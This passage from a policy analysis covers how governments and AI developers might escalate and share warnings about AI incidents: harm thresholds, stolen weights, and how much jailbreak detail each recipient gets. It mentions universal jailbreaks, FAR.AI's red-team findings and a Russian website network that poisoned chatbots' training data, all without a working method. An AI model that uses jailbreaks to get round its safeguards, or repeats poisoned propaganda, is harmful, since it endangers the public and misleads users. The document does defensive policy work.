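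The sixth check should include a minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would escalate a trivial harm that occurred in both France and Germany, which could often happen because popular models have users almost everywhere. The framework also starts with incidents, so it doesn't clearly cover a jailbreak that only a tester has used. The weapons trigger depends on whether a model has provided help, but it's unclear whether help given to a tester counts. Governments could settle this by agreeing to send an alert whenever a second team reproduces a universal jailbreak for such weapons.

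Gomez and colleagues also identify three faults in existing rules that could cause officials to miss serious cases. One is waiting for confirmed harm, which is too late when model weights have been stolen.

Another fault is judging every incident separately. Thousands of unconnected people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Anyone applying a rule to one image at a time would miss the scale.

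The third fault is a threshold that nobody can check quickly. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which could take lawyers months to establish. The researchers suggest choosing measurable substitutes for such thresholds beforehand and trying them on real cases.

Better thresholds won't help if the evidence is outside developers' own systems. A Russian network of more than 280 websites published propaganda for AI models to learn from, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its stories 33% of the time. Journalists, outside auditors and intelligence services uncovered the wider campaign, which had produced no signal in any developer's systems. Governments therefore need a way to warn developers, as well as to receive warnings from them.

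### What exists between governments

Europe has working networks for cyber emergencies and for computer failures at banks, but Gomez and colleagues found that they catch AI incidents only as a side effect. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris contain no binding thresholds or response procedures. As of April 2026, the researchers considered mandatory international arrangements for AI undeveloped.

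The testing bodies have closer ties. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. In November 2024 they and the EU AI Office joined an international network of similar bodies that works mainly on research and testing methods. These ties help people know whom to contact, but don't oblige them to do so. In June 2026 the American order prevented the British institute from helping Anthropic repair its safeguards.

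OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that a developer's own government isn't always the first to be told. An agreement between CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office should therefore require whichever receives an urgent report first to pass it to the others.

China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Paris statement in 2025, although the United States and Britain declined to sign the latter. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps set up a channel for warnings about a particular model. If a Chinese developer such as Z.ai warned its own government, it is unclear how the warning would reach Washington or Brussels.

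Rival countries can agree to warn each other about a narrow set of dangers. In 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. A similar AI agreement with China could cover stolen model weights, an imminent biological attack, and AI agents that are attacking foreign systems. Each warning would describe the danger and how to protect against it, but not how to reproduce it.

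### Leaks and misuse by governments

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before developers fix it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with 30.

The damage from a leak depends on how hard the technique is to find. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching. Keeping those secret protects little, so the developers of other vulnerable models should be told quickly. Far fewer people should be told about a jailbreak that took a specialist months to find.

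Governments may also want to use what they learn. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The next month, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals in England. An intelligence service could be similarly tempted to exploit a jailbreak, since it could use one to turn another country's best model into a hacking tool. A hostile government that hears of a theft could also learn which developer has weak security.

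These dangers are a reason to limit the details each recipient gets. The table shows one possible way to divide them for a serious jailbreak found in an American model.

| Recipient | When to tell it | What it should receive |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Within the ladder's deadline | The full method, so that it can repeat the test |
| Developers whose models may be vulnerable | At the same time as CAISI | Enough to test and repair their own models, but no harmful answers |
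| UK AISI and the EU AI Office | Within a day of CAISI | The severity and likely reach; the full method only if they will help with testing |
| Other governments, including China's | When their people face a serious danger | The nature of the danger and the protective steps |

FAR.AI used a similar approach in July. It gave the frontier companies its full report so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards, then published a redacted version. Government bodies, safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers can request the full version by explaining how they will use it. That is a fairly broad group, but the techniques were already mostly public. For a more obscure jailbreak, the developer should keep a record of everyone who receives the method.

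Recipients of a jailbreak method should promise to use it only for testing and defence. Outsiders would struggle to check that an intelligence agency had kept this promise, so the full method should go to civilian testers where possible. The NSA could still receive the severity rating, advise on likely targets, and ask for the method if the testers needed its help. Any emergency order should let the developer keep warning foreign governments and working with their testers. Otherwise, a restriction meant to contain the jailbreak could delay a fix.
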